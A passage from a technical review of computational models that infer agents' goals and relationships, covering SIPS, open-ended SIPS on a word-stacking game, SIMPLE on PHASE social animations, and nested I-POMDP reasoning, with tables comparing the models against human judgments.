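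Modelling limited planning mainly helps an observer recognise a failed plan. In one test, an agent moves through a maze with locked doors and three coloured gems, and each key works only once. The agent walks past two keys that it needs, uses its only key on the first door towards the blue gem, and gets stuck. SIPS infers that it wanted the blue gem. A Boltzmann model with exact posterior calculations favoured the red gem and stopped updating once no gem was reachable, because it cannot represent an agent that plans badly. Across ten paths through such mazes, six of them inefficient or failed, the correlation with the average judgments of eight people was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. The gap is large, but a study with eight people is only a pilot.

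SIPS also needed less computation in large problems. In the maze it examined about 2,100 states on average, while the Boltzmann method sampled 250,000 without finding usable values. In a taxi problem with only 125 states, however, the Boltzmann method ranked the true goal first in 92% of cases after three quarters of the path, against 67% for SIPS.

These tests had three to twenty possible goals, and SIPS started with ten particles per goal. For the main comparison, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues switched off the moves that propose new goals, which were hard to tune and could slow the algorithm. The savings therefore came from planning less for each goal. The paper lists the restriction to finite sets of goals as a limitation.

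### Proposing whole words

The later version, open-ended SIPS, was designed for the word-stacking game Block Words, where the observer gets no list of candidate words. Its planner is simpler than the 2020 one. The search is deterministic, and the randomness is in the agent's choice of action, which follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Two particles with the same word therefore always have the same plan, so the algorithm can merge them without losing anything.

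Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose words with an n-gram model, which predicts letters from the few letters next to them. They fitted it to English word frequencies, which they flattened so that common words wouldn't dominate. The model learns by counting letter sequences, though they note that a neural network could do the same job. Drawing a completion takes about the same time however many words are possible.

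Choosing which partial word to complete is harder, since there may be several towers on the table. The proposer starts with the tower that the last move added to. It compares the probability of that tower's letter sequence with the probability of a random sequence of the same length, and the more word-like the tower is, the more likely the proposer is to complete it. Otherwise, it treats the last move as an attempt to reach something underneath, and tries to extend another tower with one of the uncovered blocks. If that fails too, it picks a tower at random, favouring word-like ones.

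The "pink" illustration from the previous section shows what each line of the algorithm contributes. Suppose the tower reads "ink", a loose "p" lies beside it, a "t" sits on an "l", and both of the observer's particles are "pink". The person moves the "t" onto the "p".

1. The algorithm proposes two new words. No English word ends in "tp", so the proposer will usually turn to the "l" that the move uncovered and suggest "link". Suppose it draws "link" twice.
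2. It plans for "link" from the very first move, so a late suggestion has to explain the same evidence as an early one.
3. It gives "link" an importance weight.
4. It multiplies the weight of "pink" by the likelihood of the latest move. If moving a block counts as one step, there are eight possible moves. Covering the "p" turns a one-step job into a three-step job, and the Boltzmann rule gives it a probability of 0.056. For someone spelling "link", the "t" has to come off the "l" anyway, and the probability is 0.33.
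5. It resamples the four particles down to two and merges duplicates. "Link" will probably take both places.

If "pink" and "link" were the only candidates, were equally common, and explained the earlier moves equally well, the posterior for "link" would be 0.85. A proposer working alone has no step 4, so if it happens to pick the "ink" tower, it will keep suggesting "pink".

Step 3 is more complicated than it looks because the proposer picks a tower before it picks a word. The true probability of proposing "link" is therefore a sum over all the towers that could have led to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid the sum by dividing by the probability of the word given the tower that the proposer actually picked. On average this gives the right weight, provided that every tower could have led to the word. Otherwise, the word's average weight is multiplied by the chance of picking a tower that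 could. For example, a word that can be reached only from a tower that the proposer picks half the time would get half the correct weight on average.

### How people played the game

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the algorithm as a model of human guessing. They recruited 100 people, each of whom watched eight of 16 scenarios. The video paused at several points, and participants typed any words of three to eight letters that they thought the person might be spelling. They could add and remove guesses, and earned less for a correct guess if they had listed many others. The researchers treated each participant's belief as spread evenly over the listed words.

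The scenarios fell into four conditions. In the first, completing the latest tower was a good strategy. In the second, as in the "pink" example, a move made an obvious completion irrational. In the third, the garden-path scenarios, the opening moves suggested a plausible word but turned out to be preparation for a different one. In the fourth, the target words were long or unusual, such as "chump" and "wizard".

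Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared three models: the hybrid, exact inference over all 145 to 807 possible words, and the proposer alone. They measured the similarity of two sets of beliefs by adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each word and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. This overlap is 1 for identical beliefs and 0 for beliefs with no word in common. If one observer is certain of "take" and another is split evenly between "take" and "make", their overlap is 0.33. The table below shows the values they report for two particles or two guesses. The column for other people comes from repeatedly splitting the participants into halves and comparing the halves.

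| Condition | Other people | Hybrid | Exact inference | Guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion is enough | 0.508 | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Obvious completion is irrational | 0.456 | 0.392 | 0.314 | 0.330 |
| Garden paths | 0.386 | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.260 |
| Unusual words | 0.428 | 0.360 | 0.327 | 0.295 |
| Overall | 0.439 | 0.354 | 0.309 | 0.303 |

The hybrid matches people's guesses best in every condition, though it closes only about a third of the overall gap between exact inference and human agreement. Its lead is largest where an obvious completion is irrational. In one such scenario, the target word is "stake", and after ten moves an "m" goes on top of an "f". Someone planning to spell "make" or "fake" wouldn't do that. People, exact inference and the hybrid all favoured "take", while the proposer alone still favoured "make". The proposer's overlap with people's guesses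 was 0.17, against 0.50 for the hybrid.

The hybrid differs from exact inference in garden-path scenarios, where the early moves suggest the wrong words. In one scenario, they suggest "atom" and "custom", but the person is spelling "mother". After eight moves, when blocks for "her" were coming together, people and the hybrid with two particles still gave a lot of weight to the early words. The proposer had already switched to words such as "her" and "other", because it keeps no record of earlier guesses. With more particles, the hybrid recovers from misleading early moves more easily than people do, since it draws new words after every move. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may generate new guesses only when they need them.

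Two particles gave a slightly better fit than larger numbers. With five to fifty particles, the overlap was between 0.336 and 0.342, still above that of exact inference. Two particles also came closest to how much people's answers varied. The comparison averages 100 runs of the algorithm and averages a group of people, so it doesn't show that each person has only two words in mind. Many runs with two words each can resemble a group in which most people list more.

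There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the hybrid's lead:

- The researchers chose the number of particles, the proposal strategy and two settings of the letter model to match the same human data. Exact inference had no such settings of its own. But they had already tuned the planner and the prior using exact inference, and the best setting they found anywhere in that search gave it only 0.317.
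- They excluded 175 of the 800 responses because the participants never changed their guesses or never removed any. The paper treats this as failure to follow the instructions, which is reasonable, but these are also the people who behaved least like a filter that discards bad hypotheses.
- Another measure of difference, total variation distance, still favours the hybrid with two particles. With five or more, the hybrid does about as well as the proposer alone, and at fifty the proposer is slightly ahead.

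The evidence that people check their guesses against the person's actions is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of particles. In the condition where completion could mislead, people gave the true word an average probability of 0.179, more than the proposer did with any number of guesses (0.134 to 0.159).

### How much a weak proposer matters

The choice of which tower to complete turned out to be important. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried four strategies, with and without the planner's scores. These are the results for ten particles or guesses, where accuracy means the average probability given to the true word:

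| Which tower the proposer completes | Accuracy, guessing alone | Accuracy, with scoring | Overlap with people, guessing alone | Overlap with people, with scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any word-like tower | 0.072 | 0.156 | 0.217 | 0.297 |
| One that an uncovered block could extend | 0.068 | 0.160 | 0.221 | 0.306 |
| The latest tower | 0.139 | 0.184 | 0.301 | 0.317 |
| The latest tower, then one that an uncovered block could extend | 0.135 | 0.183 | 0.309 | 0.342 |

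Scoring more than doubles the accuracy of the two weak strategies, which brings them above the best unscored strategy and about level with exact inference, at 0.153. They are still less accurate than the better proposers when those are scored too. Scoring helps less with only two particles, where picking any word-like tower gets 0.115 after scoring.

The better hybrids are also more accurate than exact inference, even though they are meant to approximate it. If the importance weights had fully corrected for the proposer, all four strategies would give the same answer as exact inference, but even with fifty particles their accuracy ranges from 0.160 to 0.176. So the proposer was still influencing the result. One likely reason is that fifty particles can represent at most fifty words. The rest get zero probability, which leaves more for words that complete a visible tower, and those words are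 often right in this game. The approximate weights in step 3 may also favor these words. The proposer's influence helped here because it suited the task, but a proposer that favored the wrong words could make the results less accurate.

Proposals can miss unusual words, because a word with a low proposal probability may never be scored, whereas a low prior only lowers its score. In the "chump" scenario, the moves were designed to make "jump" and "hump" look likely. Exact inference scored every word, so it gave "chump" a significant probability after ten moves despite its low prior. Most people didn't think of "chump" until the twelfth move, which was the last judgment point, and the hybrid with two particles mostly missed it too.

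Letter statistics only help with spelling. For other tasks, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest learning which subgoals tend to go together, so that a system that sees someone boil a kettle proposes making tea as a goal. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a later system for robot arms, keeps the particle filter and gets its candidate goals from a language model.

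## How are two agents' goals and their relationship inferred together?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues planned a separate route for each of their two walkers, which was reasonable because the walkers ignored each other. Separate planning doesn't work for agents who help or obstruct each other, because the observer has to infer both goals and the relationship together. If Red drags a ball away from Green, Red may want the ball, may be getting it past a wall for Green, or may want Green to fail.

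SIMPLE (simulation, planning and local estimation) is an inverse planning model that infers two agents' goals and their relationship together. *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it along with a set of animations to test it on, and *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later compared it with more people and newer networks. SIMPLE builds on the model in *Adventures in Flatland* (Shu, Kryven and colleagues), which also combined inverse planning with simulated physics and predicted people's judgments better than models based on visual cues did.

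### The animations

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people who watched a film of a few moving shapes described chasing, hiding and stealing. The 500 PHASE animations imitate that film. Each lasts 10 to 25 seconds and shows two agents in a room with walls, up to two balls and four coloured landmarks. The agents see only what lies in a cone in front of them. They differ in size and strength, so one may be too weak to move a ball or too big to get through a gap. A planner chooses each agent's actions, and a physics engine simulates the resulting forces and collisions.

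An agent can have one of 14 physical goals: going to one of the four landmarks, moving one of the two balls to a landmark, approaching the other agent, or getting away from it. Instead of a physical goal, it can have the social goal of helping or hindering the other agent. With the cost of acting written as a subtraction, the reward to agent i is

reward to i = (1 − |α|) × (reward for i's own goal) + α × (reward for j's goal) − (cost of i's action)

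The social weight α is 1, 0 or −1. Suppose Green gets a reward of 10 when the ball reaches the yellow landmark. If Red's weight is 1, Red also gets 10, so it helps. If the weight is −1, Red loses 10, so it tries to keep the ball away. If the weight is 0, Red ignores Green's reward and pursues its own goal.

The early help-or-hinder model of Ullman and colleagues used a similar reward, but its social weight could vary in size. In PHASE, a helper has no physical goal of its own, so the formula can't describe an agent that helps another while pursuing a physical goal of its own. Netanyahu and colleagues also assume that the agents know each other's goals, so the agents don't need nested reasoning about what the other wants. Each agent still has to guess the location of things it can't see.

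The relationship depends on the goals as well as the weights. Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, collected ratings from 308 people. In 296 of the 500 animations, neither agent had a goal of helping or hindering, yet the most common rating was friendly for 80 of these and adversarial for 120. Two agents carrying a ball to the same place look like friends even if each only wants the ball there. SIMPLE therefore counts a pair as friendly if one is helping the other, or if both have a weight of 0 and the same goal. Hindering and conflicting goals count as adversarial, and everything else is neutral.

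### One hypothesis, six unknowns

Each hypothesis in SIMPLE contains a goal, a social weight and a strength for each of the two agents. Strength matters because an agent that stops pushing a ball may have lost interest or be too weak to move it.

SIMPLE assumes that at most one agent has a social goal, which leaves five combinations of weights. With 14 goals per agent, that makes 980 combinations of goals and weights. Many are equivalent because a helper's or hinderer's own goal doesn't affect its reward. Removing the duplicates leaves 252. If each agent can have any of the four strength levels used in the animations, there are 4,032 hypotheses.

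SIMPLE scores a hypothesis by simulating the whole animation and measuring how far the result is from what the observer saw:

P(observed | h) = exp(−β × total distance between simulated and observed states)

In this formula, β = 0.05 sets how quickly the score falls as the simulation drifts from the observations. It is not the rationality parameter. A simulation with a total distance of 20 scores 0.37, and one with a total distance of 60 scores 0.05.

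Each simulation takes a lot of computation. Each agent makes a new plan four times a second. Its planner keeps 50 guesses about the parts of the room the agent can't see, searches for a plan under each guess, and tries 1,000 short sequences of actions before choosing a move. For a ten-second animation with two agents, that comes to 80,000 trial sequences per hypothesis. Scoring all 4,032 hypotheses would take over 300 million.

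### Proposing from the worst-fitting stretch

SIMPLE simulates at most 105 hypotheses per animation. It works like this:

1. It draws 15 hypotheses, using simple cues from the whole animation, such as which landmark each agent moved towards.
2. It simulates each hypothesis and compares the result with the observed movements.
3. For each hypothesis, it picks a stretch of ten time steps (2.5 seconds), favouring stretches where the simulation fits badly.
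4. It proposes a new hypothesis using only the cues from that stretch, and simulates the whole animation again.
5. It accepts or rejects the new hypothesis with a Metropolis–Hastings step.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 six times, then adds up the weights of the hypotheses that contain each goal.

Looking at a short stretch of an animation helps when its end is misleading. Suppose Green pushes a ball towards the yellow landmark until Red blocks it, and the two struggle in the middle of the room until the animation ends. The ball's final position reveals little about either goal. If a hypothesis has Green heading for the blue landmark, its simulation will diverge from the animation in the first few seconds, and the cues from those seconds suggest yellow.

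Netanyahu and colleagues measured how much these updates help on 100 test animations, which contain 200 goals to identify.

| Version of SIMPLE | Goals correct | Relationships correct |
|---|---|---|
| Initial proposals only | 0.795 | 0.82 |
| Updates based on the whole animation | 0.835 | 0.84 |
| Updates based on a badly fitting stretch | 0.870 | 0.88 |

The full version identifies 15 more goals than the initial proposals alone, but runs seven times as many simulations. Seven of the 15 come from choosing a short stretch instead of the whole animation, and seven goals is a small difference on a test of this size.

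### How little SIMPLE learns

The appendix to the 2026 paper shows that SIMPLE draws the social weights at random, regardless of the agents' movements. A third of the time neither agent has a social goal, a third of the time one is a helper, and a third of the time one is a hinderer. The only learned part is a small two-layer neural network that estimates the agents' strengths. The 2021 paper lists its inputs as the average, highest and lowest speeds and accelerations.

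The goal proposals use a fixed formula based on distances:

Q(g | S) ∝ exp(γ × (2 × distance to g at the end of the stretch − distance to g at the start))

Here S is the observed stretch and γ is 10. Both papers explain that the formula should favour goals the agent has reached or moved towards, but as printed it does the opposite. Suppose an agent starts 4 units from both the yellow and the blue landmark, and ends 1 unit from yellow and 6 from blue. The expression in the outer brackets is −2 for yellow and 8 for blue, so the printed formula almost always proposes blue. A minus sign in front of γ would make the formula match the explanation.

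With either sign, γ = 10 concentrates the proposals heavily. A goal whose score is worse by 0.5 comes up about 150 times less often, so 15 draws can easily miss it. The random social weights cover every option but waste many simulations on relationships that don't fit the movements. A trained recognition network could improve on both.

### An acceptance ratio printed upside down

Both papers print the probability of accepting a new hypothesis h′ in place of the current one h as

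min{1, [Q(h′ | S′) · P(s | h′)] / [Q(h | S′) · P(s | h)]}

where s is the observed animation and S′ is the chosen stretch. In the standard rule, the two Q terms are the other way up, which cancels the proposer's bias.

The printed rule, taken literally, would count the bias twice, because favoured hypotheses would be both proposed more often and accepted more easily. For a fixed stretch and equal priors, the chain would, in the long run, spend time at each hypothesis in proportion to Q² times the likelihood. The 2021 paper also weights the final hypotheses by their likelihoods, which would count the likelihood twice if the chain had already converged.

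The four-goal example from earlier shows the size of these effects. Goal A had the highest likelihood, but the network favoured B.

| Rule, run for a long time | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Printed ratio | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Printed ratio, then weighting by likelihood | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Standard ratio, then weighting by likelihood | 0.94 | 0.06 |

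We can't tell from the printed formula what the program computes, and six updates are too few for these long-run figures to apply exactly. Inverting the ratio wouldn't make the method exact, because the ratio also omits the probability of choosing a particular stretch, which depends on the current hypothesis. Accuracy scores are a weak check on these problems because a method can rank the right goal first and still give it the wrong probability.

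### SIMPLE against neural networks

Netanyahu and colleagues compared SIMPLE with two neural networks that had recognised group activities well in other videos. The 2-Level LSTM tracks each agent and object over time and then combines this information, while ARG represents the relations between agents and objects as a graph. The researchers trained both networks on 320 animations and validated them on 80. Most of the 100 test animations used room layouts that neither network had seen.

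| | Top goal correct | True goal in top three | Relationship correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.970 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| SIMPLE | 0.870 | 0.910 | 0.88 |
| 2-Level LSTM | 0.405 | 0.735 | 0.77 |
| ARG | 0.485 | 0.805 | 0.61 |

SIMPLE's lead is large, but it had the advantage of scoring hypotheses with the same planner and physics engine that generated the animations, so its assumptions about the agents were correct. It wouldn't have this advantage on videos of real people. Netanyahu and colleagues did check that the animations look natural by having people control the agents in matching scenes. Viewers rated how likely people were to behave as the agents did, giving the human-controlled videos 4.06 out of 5 and the PHASE animations 3.98.

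If a network like ARG proposed three goals per agent, the planner would have only nine pairs to score. But the true goal was among ARG's top three only 80.5% of the time, so if the misses were independent, the proposals would include both true goals in about 65% of animations. To include both more often, the network would have to propose more goals or train on more examples.

SIMPLE can also predict what happens next by simulating forwards from the goals it has inferred. Given five seconds of observations, it predicted the next five with an average position error of 3.84, compared with 7.02 and 7.08 for two networks trained to predict movement.

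### The 2026 study and competing goals

Ying and colleagues recruited 200 people, each of whom watched ten of the 100 test animations. For each agent, participants chose from a list of 36 goals, which included keeping an agent or ball away from a landmark. They also rated the two agents' relationship.

People's accuracy in the 2026 study was 0.78 for goals and 0.89 for relationships, down from 0.97 and 0.99 in 2021, but much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. The 2021 figures are the accuracy of the most common answer for each animation, while the 2026 figures are the average accuracy of individual participants. If 20 people each have a 78% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. Real mistakes cluster on the hard animations, so the benefit of pooling answers is smaller. The longer list of goals may also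 have made the 2026 task harder.

Ying and colleagues found no significant difference between SIMPLE and people in inferring relationships, or in inferring goals in three of the four types of scenario. But they compared SIMPLE with the average individual, and the most common answer from a group would be harder to match.

The 2026 study included three other models:

- **SocialGNN**, a neural network by Malik and Isik, represents each frame as a graph, with links between agents and objects that are touching. It originally predicted only the relationship, so Ying and colleagues extended it to predict goals. They describe training it on 500 PHASE videos, which is the size of the whole dataset. If that included the test animations, the comparison favoured SocialGNN.
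- **Gemini 2.5 Pro**, a general-purpose model from Google that handles video and text, received a description of the task and gave probabilities for ten goals per agent.
- **Predicate inverse planning** keeps the inference over goals but replaces the physics with simple facts, such as whether an agent is touching a ball.

SIMPLE had the highest overall accuracy of the four models. Its probabilities correlated with people's answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, while the other models stayed below 0.6. The answers of two halves of the participants correlated at 0.92 and 0.96, so SIMPLE agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The Gemini result comes from one 2025 model with one prompt, so it doesn't show how newer models would do.

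The model without physics did well at recognising neutral relationships between agents with unrelated goals, but identified only 35% of those agents' goals.

SIMPLE did worst on competing goals, where both agents want the same ball in different places. It identified 59% of these goals (95% interval 41% to 77%), while people identified 76%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In one example, Red and Green each want to take the blue ball to a different landmark, and Green eventually steals it. SIMPLE identifies Red's goal but infers that Green mainly wants to keep the ball away from Red's landmark. Green would struggle for the ball in nearly the same way with either goal, so its actions only distinguish the two once it has the ball and takes it somewhere.

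The SocialGNN network often misclassified competitors as collaborators, because two agents pulling on one ball move together much as they would if they were carrying it. It got none of the relationships right in competing scenarios, while SIMPLE got 91% right. The jerky movement didn't fit a shared destination, so SIMPLE could infer competition even when it inferred the wrong destinations.

### Two kinds of model, each with part of the answer

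Malik and Isik's earlier comparison was more favourable to SocialGNN. They trained it on people's relationship ratings, whereas SIMPLE received no human data. On the 400 standard animations, SocialGNN predicted the most common human rating better than SIMPLE. On the 100 animations with new layouts and interactions, SIMPLE was better, but it used thousands of times as much computing power.

They also tested whether the two models explain the same parts of people's judgments. For every pair of animations, they measured how differently people rated the two and how differently each model represented them. They then correlated the human differences with each model's differences, after removing from the latter whatever the other model could explain. On the standard animations, the remaining correlation was 0.43 for SocialGNN and 0.14 for SIMPLE. On the new ones, it was 0.34 and 0.33. Each model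 therefore explains part of people's judgments that the other doesn't.

Learned models have kept improving at recognising relationships. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, adjusted a video network using people's judgments about which of three clips of real interactions was the odd one out. With a small classifier trained on the 400 standard animations, the network got 81% of the relationships right on the 100 new ones, up from 55% before the adjustment and close to the average human agreement of about 83%. It works directly from video, while SIMPLE needs the positions of everything in the room. But this test had only three possible answers and didn't cover goals.

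Brain scans also suggest that people use both kinds of computation. Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, scanned people while they watched 50 PHASE animations, and analysed data from 25 of the participants. In the right side of the brain, SocialGNN and SIMPLE each explained activity that the other didn't, both in the posterior superior temporal sulcus (pSTS), which responds to visible interactions, and in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), which is involved in thinking about other people's beliefs. The researchers had expected SocialGNN to match the pSTS and SIMPLE to match the TPJ.

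*Investigating the neural computations underlying visual social inference* (Malik, Shu and colleagues, 2024) suggested that SocialGNN matches areas further back in the brain and SIMPLE matches areas further forward. The 2026 study couldn't test the claim about SIMPLE because responses in the forward areas weren't reliable enough to analyse.

The timing offers a hint about how the two computations might fit together. The match with SocialGNN rose early in each animation and then fell, while the match with SIMPLE grew gradually. This analysis was exploratory, and the difference in timing was statistically significant only in the pSTS. There are two further reasons for caution:

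- The researchers chose animations on which the two models disagreed, which makes separate contributions easier to find.
- They represented SIMPLE by its three relationship probabilities. Adding its goal probabilities made no significant difference, so the scans provide little evidence about how the brain represents goals.

Malik and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which a fast visual model supplies the prior for inverse planning. Any bias in that prior stays in the posterior, so a network that tends to mistake competitors for collaborators would bias the final answer toward collaboration. Importance weights would correct this bias if the network supplied only the proposal.

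Ying and colleagues acknowledge that SIMPLE requires a lot of computation, because each inference takes many simulations over several rounds. They doubt that people work this way when they perceive social situations quickly and effortlessly. They suggest training a network to match the posteriors from explicit inference, but leave this to future work. Such a network would also learn any errors in those posteriors, so the acceptance rule would need to be checked before training.

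## How is reasoning about another agent's reasoning made affordable?

The agents in the PHASE animations know each other's goals, but real helpers usually have to infer them. For example, someone helping a friend move house has to guess which room a lamp belongs in. If he takes it to the wrong room, an observer has to decide whether he is hindering his friend on purpose or guessed wrong, which requires inferring what he inferred about his friend's goal.

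The standard model for reasoning about another agent's reasoning is the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first appeared in 2005) defines it as a stack of levels, each containing beliefs about the level below. Solving it exactly takes too much computation for all but tiny problems. Jha and colleagues keep the levels and train neural networks to propose hypotheses at each one, and a planner then scores those hypotheses.

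### Beliefs about beliefs

An ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes one agent who can't see everything. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation.

The usual example is the tiger game, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Finding the prize is worth 10, finding the tiger is worth −100, and listening at the doors is worth −1. Listening gives the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose Alice starts with no idea where the tiger is and hears a growl on the left. She now believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. Opening the right door would be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so she should listen again. A second growl on the left raises her belief to 0.97, and the right door is then worth about 6.7.

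Now Bob plays too. Whenever either of them opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, and everything Bob has learned about its position becomes worthless. He therefore needs to predict when Alice will open a door, which depends on what she has heard. The I-POMDP builds his belief up in levels:

- A level-0 agent has a belief only about the tiger. It treats other agents as noise, as if doors sometimes opened by themselves.
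- A level-1 agent has a belief about the tiger and about a level-0 model of the other agent, which includes that agent's belief and reward function.
- A level-2 agent has a belief about the tiger and about a level-1 model of the other agent, and so on.

Suppose Bob is at level 1, knows that Alice started with no idea, and hears a growl on the left while both of them are listening. If Alice thinks she is alone, his belief looks like this:

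| Where the tiger is | Alice's probability that it is on the left | Bob's probability for this row |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Bob is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and about 75% sure that Alice thinks so too. A level-2 agent would need a probability for every table like this one that Bob might have.

The tables are finite only because Bob knew Alice's starting belief. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014, first published in 2009) explains that without this knowledge, Alice's belief could be any number between 0 and 1, so Bob's level-1 belief would be a pair of curves, one for each position of the tiger. A level-2 belief would be a distribution over such curves, which may have no finite description.

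### Why one update sets off another

After each move, Bob has to update his table. His new probability that the tiger is at s′ and that Alice has belief b′ is proportional to

Σ P(s, b) · P(a | b) · P(s′ | s, a) · P(o_Bob | s′, a) · P(o | s′, a) · [b′ = update(b, a, o)]

The sum runs over the previous tiger positions s, Alice's previous beliefs b, the actions a she might have taken and the observations o she might have made. Bob's own action also affects these probabilities, but the formula leaves it out for brevity. The last factor is 1 if Alice, after doing a and hearing o, would have changed her belief from b to b′, and 0 otherwise.

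Bob can look up most of these factors in the rules of the game, but he has to compute two of them. P(a | b) is the probability that Alice takes action a given her belief b, so Bob has to solve her planning problem for every belief she might have. Bob also has to run update(b, a, o), which is Alice's own inference. If Alice is at level 1, both calculations require planning and inference for the level-0 Bob that she models. The recursion stops at level 0, which is an ordinary POMDP.

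Planning also requires more inference. To choose a good move, Bob has to work out how it would change Alice's beliefs, which affect what she does next.

According to Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, if an agent considers at most M models of the other agent at each level, solving a level-ℓ problem is equivalent to solving on the order of M^ℓ POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 1,000 POMDPs at level 3. Even one POMDP is hard to solve, and no algorithm can solve every POMDP with an unlimited time horizon.

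Game theorists often avoid the levels by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies such that nobody gains by switching alone. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object that a game can have many equilibria with no clear way to choose between them, and that an equilibrium doesn't specify what an agent should do when others depart from it. In their own approach, an agent with a fixed number of levels can fail to predict a more sophisticated one. Adding levels can't fully fix this, because an agent that modelled everyone perfectly would have to model their models of itself, which leads to a contradiction much like the one in the halting problem.

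### Sampling every level

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz replaced the full table with particles. In their interactive particle filter, each particle contains a state of the world and a model of Alice, including her belief, which at higher levels is itself a set of particles. At each step, the filter does the following for every particle:

1. It solves Alice's planning problem and predicts her action.
2. It moves the world forward using that action and Bob's.
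3. It works out what Alice might have observed, and updates her belief by running another filter one level down.

The filter then weights each particle by how well it predicts Bob's own observation, and resamples the particles. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz preferred this to Markov chain methods such as Metropolis–Hastings because those would solve many models of Alice and then reject them.

The filter can concentrate on likely beliefs, but the number of particles still grows exponentially with the level of reasoning. If each level uses 100 particles, the filter needs 100 for level 1 reasoning, 10,000 for level 2 and a million for level 3. It is also a bootstrap filter, so it moves each particle forward before using the latest observation. It therefore plans for many particles that end up in states the observation makes unlikely.

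Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate (2018), in *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs*, applied nested sampling to a pursuit through a map of Bremen. A chaser looks for a runner, who knows where the chaser is and tries to stay out of sight. Seaman and colleagues wrote each agent as a probabilistic program that calls another one:

- The chaser's program picks a destination and a route, then imagines several runners and gives the route a higher weight the longer it would keep them in view.
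- The runner's program picks a start, a destination and a route, then imagines a chaser and gives the route a lower weight the longer the runner would be visible.
- The imagined chaser just walks to a random destination, which ends the recursion.

The runner's visibility depends on the chaser's past positions as well as future ones. A route that would have crossed the chaser's view earlier gets a low weight, so the chaser learns from not having seen anyone.

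With K chaser routes and L imagined runners for each, the programs plan K × (1 + 2L) routes at every time step, or 210 when K and L are both 10. Seaman and colleagues reduce one source of error by using weighted samples from one level as proposals for the next, instead of averaging the rewards first. But the programs draw starts and destinations uniformly from ten locations, so much of the planning is for runners that don't fit what the chaser has seen.

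Graphics processors also help by doing many calculations at once. Chandra and colleagues describe memo, a programming language that runs models on these processors. It has words such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses", which a modeller can nest to describe what Alice thinks Bob wants. Small nested models run quickly in memo, but the number of calculations still multiplies with each level of nesting.

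Another option is to drop the explicit levels. IPOMDP-Net (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2019) is a neural network that approximates the nested belief update by updating its hidden state. Jha and colleagues point out that it can generate actions for an agent with a given goal but can't infer a goal from observed actions, and doesn't estimate its uncertainty. They were promoting a competing method, but the limitation matters for an observer, who can't tell from the hidden state what Bob thinks Alice wants.

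### One network per level

Jha and colleagues keep the I-POMDP and train recognition networks to propose hypotheses at each level. Say that Bob is reasoning about Alice. A hypothesis at level ℓ contains, for each time step,

(state of the world s, Alice's belief b at level ℓ − 1, Alice's goal g)

The proposal is a product over time steps, and at each step it has three factors:

q(s, b, g | …) = q(s | …) · q(b | …) · q(g | …)

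The dots stand for the previous hypothesis and everything Bob has seen and done. One network proposes states for every level. Each level has its own network for proposing goals, because an agent who thinks about others behaves differently from one who ignores them, even when both have the same goal.

Alice's new belief follows from her previous belief, her last action and what she has just observed, so the method computes it with a particle update instead of having a network propose it. In the AAAI 2024 version, Jha and colleagues note that the model and the proposal then give the belief the same probability. These probabilities cancel in the importance weight.

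The drawback of this simplification is that Alice can be wrong only about things she couldn't see, or because the particle update is imprecise. The model of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues could infer that an agent believed in a wall that wasn't there, but no part of this model would propose such a belief.

The importance weight of a hypothesis is

w = Σ P(s | a_Bob, a_Alice) · π(a_Alice | b, g) / [q(s | Bob's observations and actions) · q(g | Bob's observations and actions)]

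where the sum runs over the actions Alice might have taken, and π is the policy of her planner one level down. The simulator and the planner supply the top of the fraction, and the networks supply the bottom. As printed, the formula has no prior for the goal and no probability for Bob's own observations. Leaving out the prior makes no difference if all goals are equally likely, and leaving out the observations makes none if every sampled state reproduces them exactly. Otherwise the weight needs both.

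Jha and colleagues train the networks from the bottom up. In their driving experiment, this took three rounds:

1. They simulated drivers who ignore each other's minds, and trained the state network to recover the positions of all the cars from what one driver saw.
2. They simulated more drivers of this kind, who now used the state network, and trained the level-1 goal network to recover their goals.
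3. They simulated drivers who infer each other's goals using the networks from the first two rounds, and trained the level-2 goal network on them.

Without the earlier networks, every simulated driver in the third round would have to do exact inference about the others before each move. The training loss is the same as in inference compilation, so the networks learn to cover every plausible goal.

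The networks reduce the number of hypotheses at each level, but the total still multiplies with each added level, because each sampled hypothesis contains a belief, and each belief is a set of particles from the level below. Suppose exact inference needs 100 hypotheses per level and ten proposals do nearly as well. The total then drops from 10,000 to 100 at level 2 and from a million to 1,000 at level 3, which is still ten times as many as level 2.

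### A step in Construction, by hand

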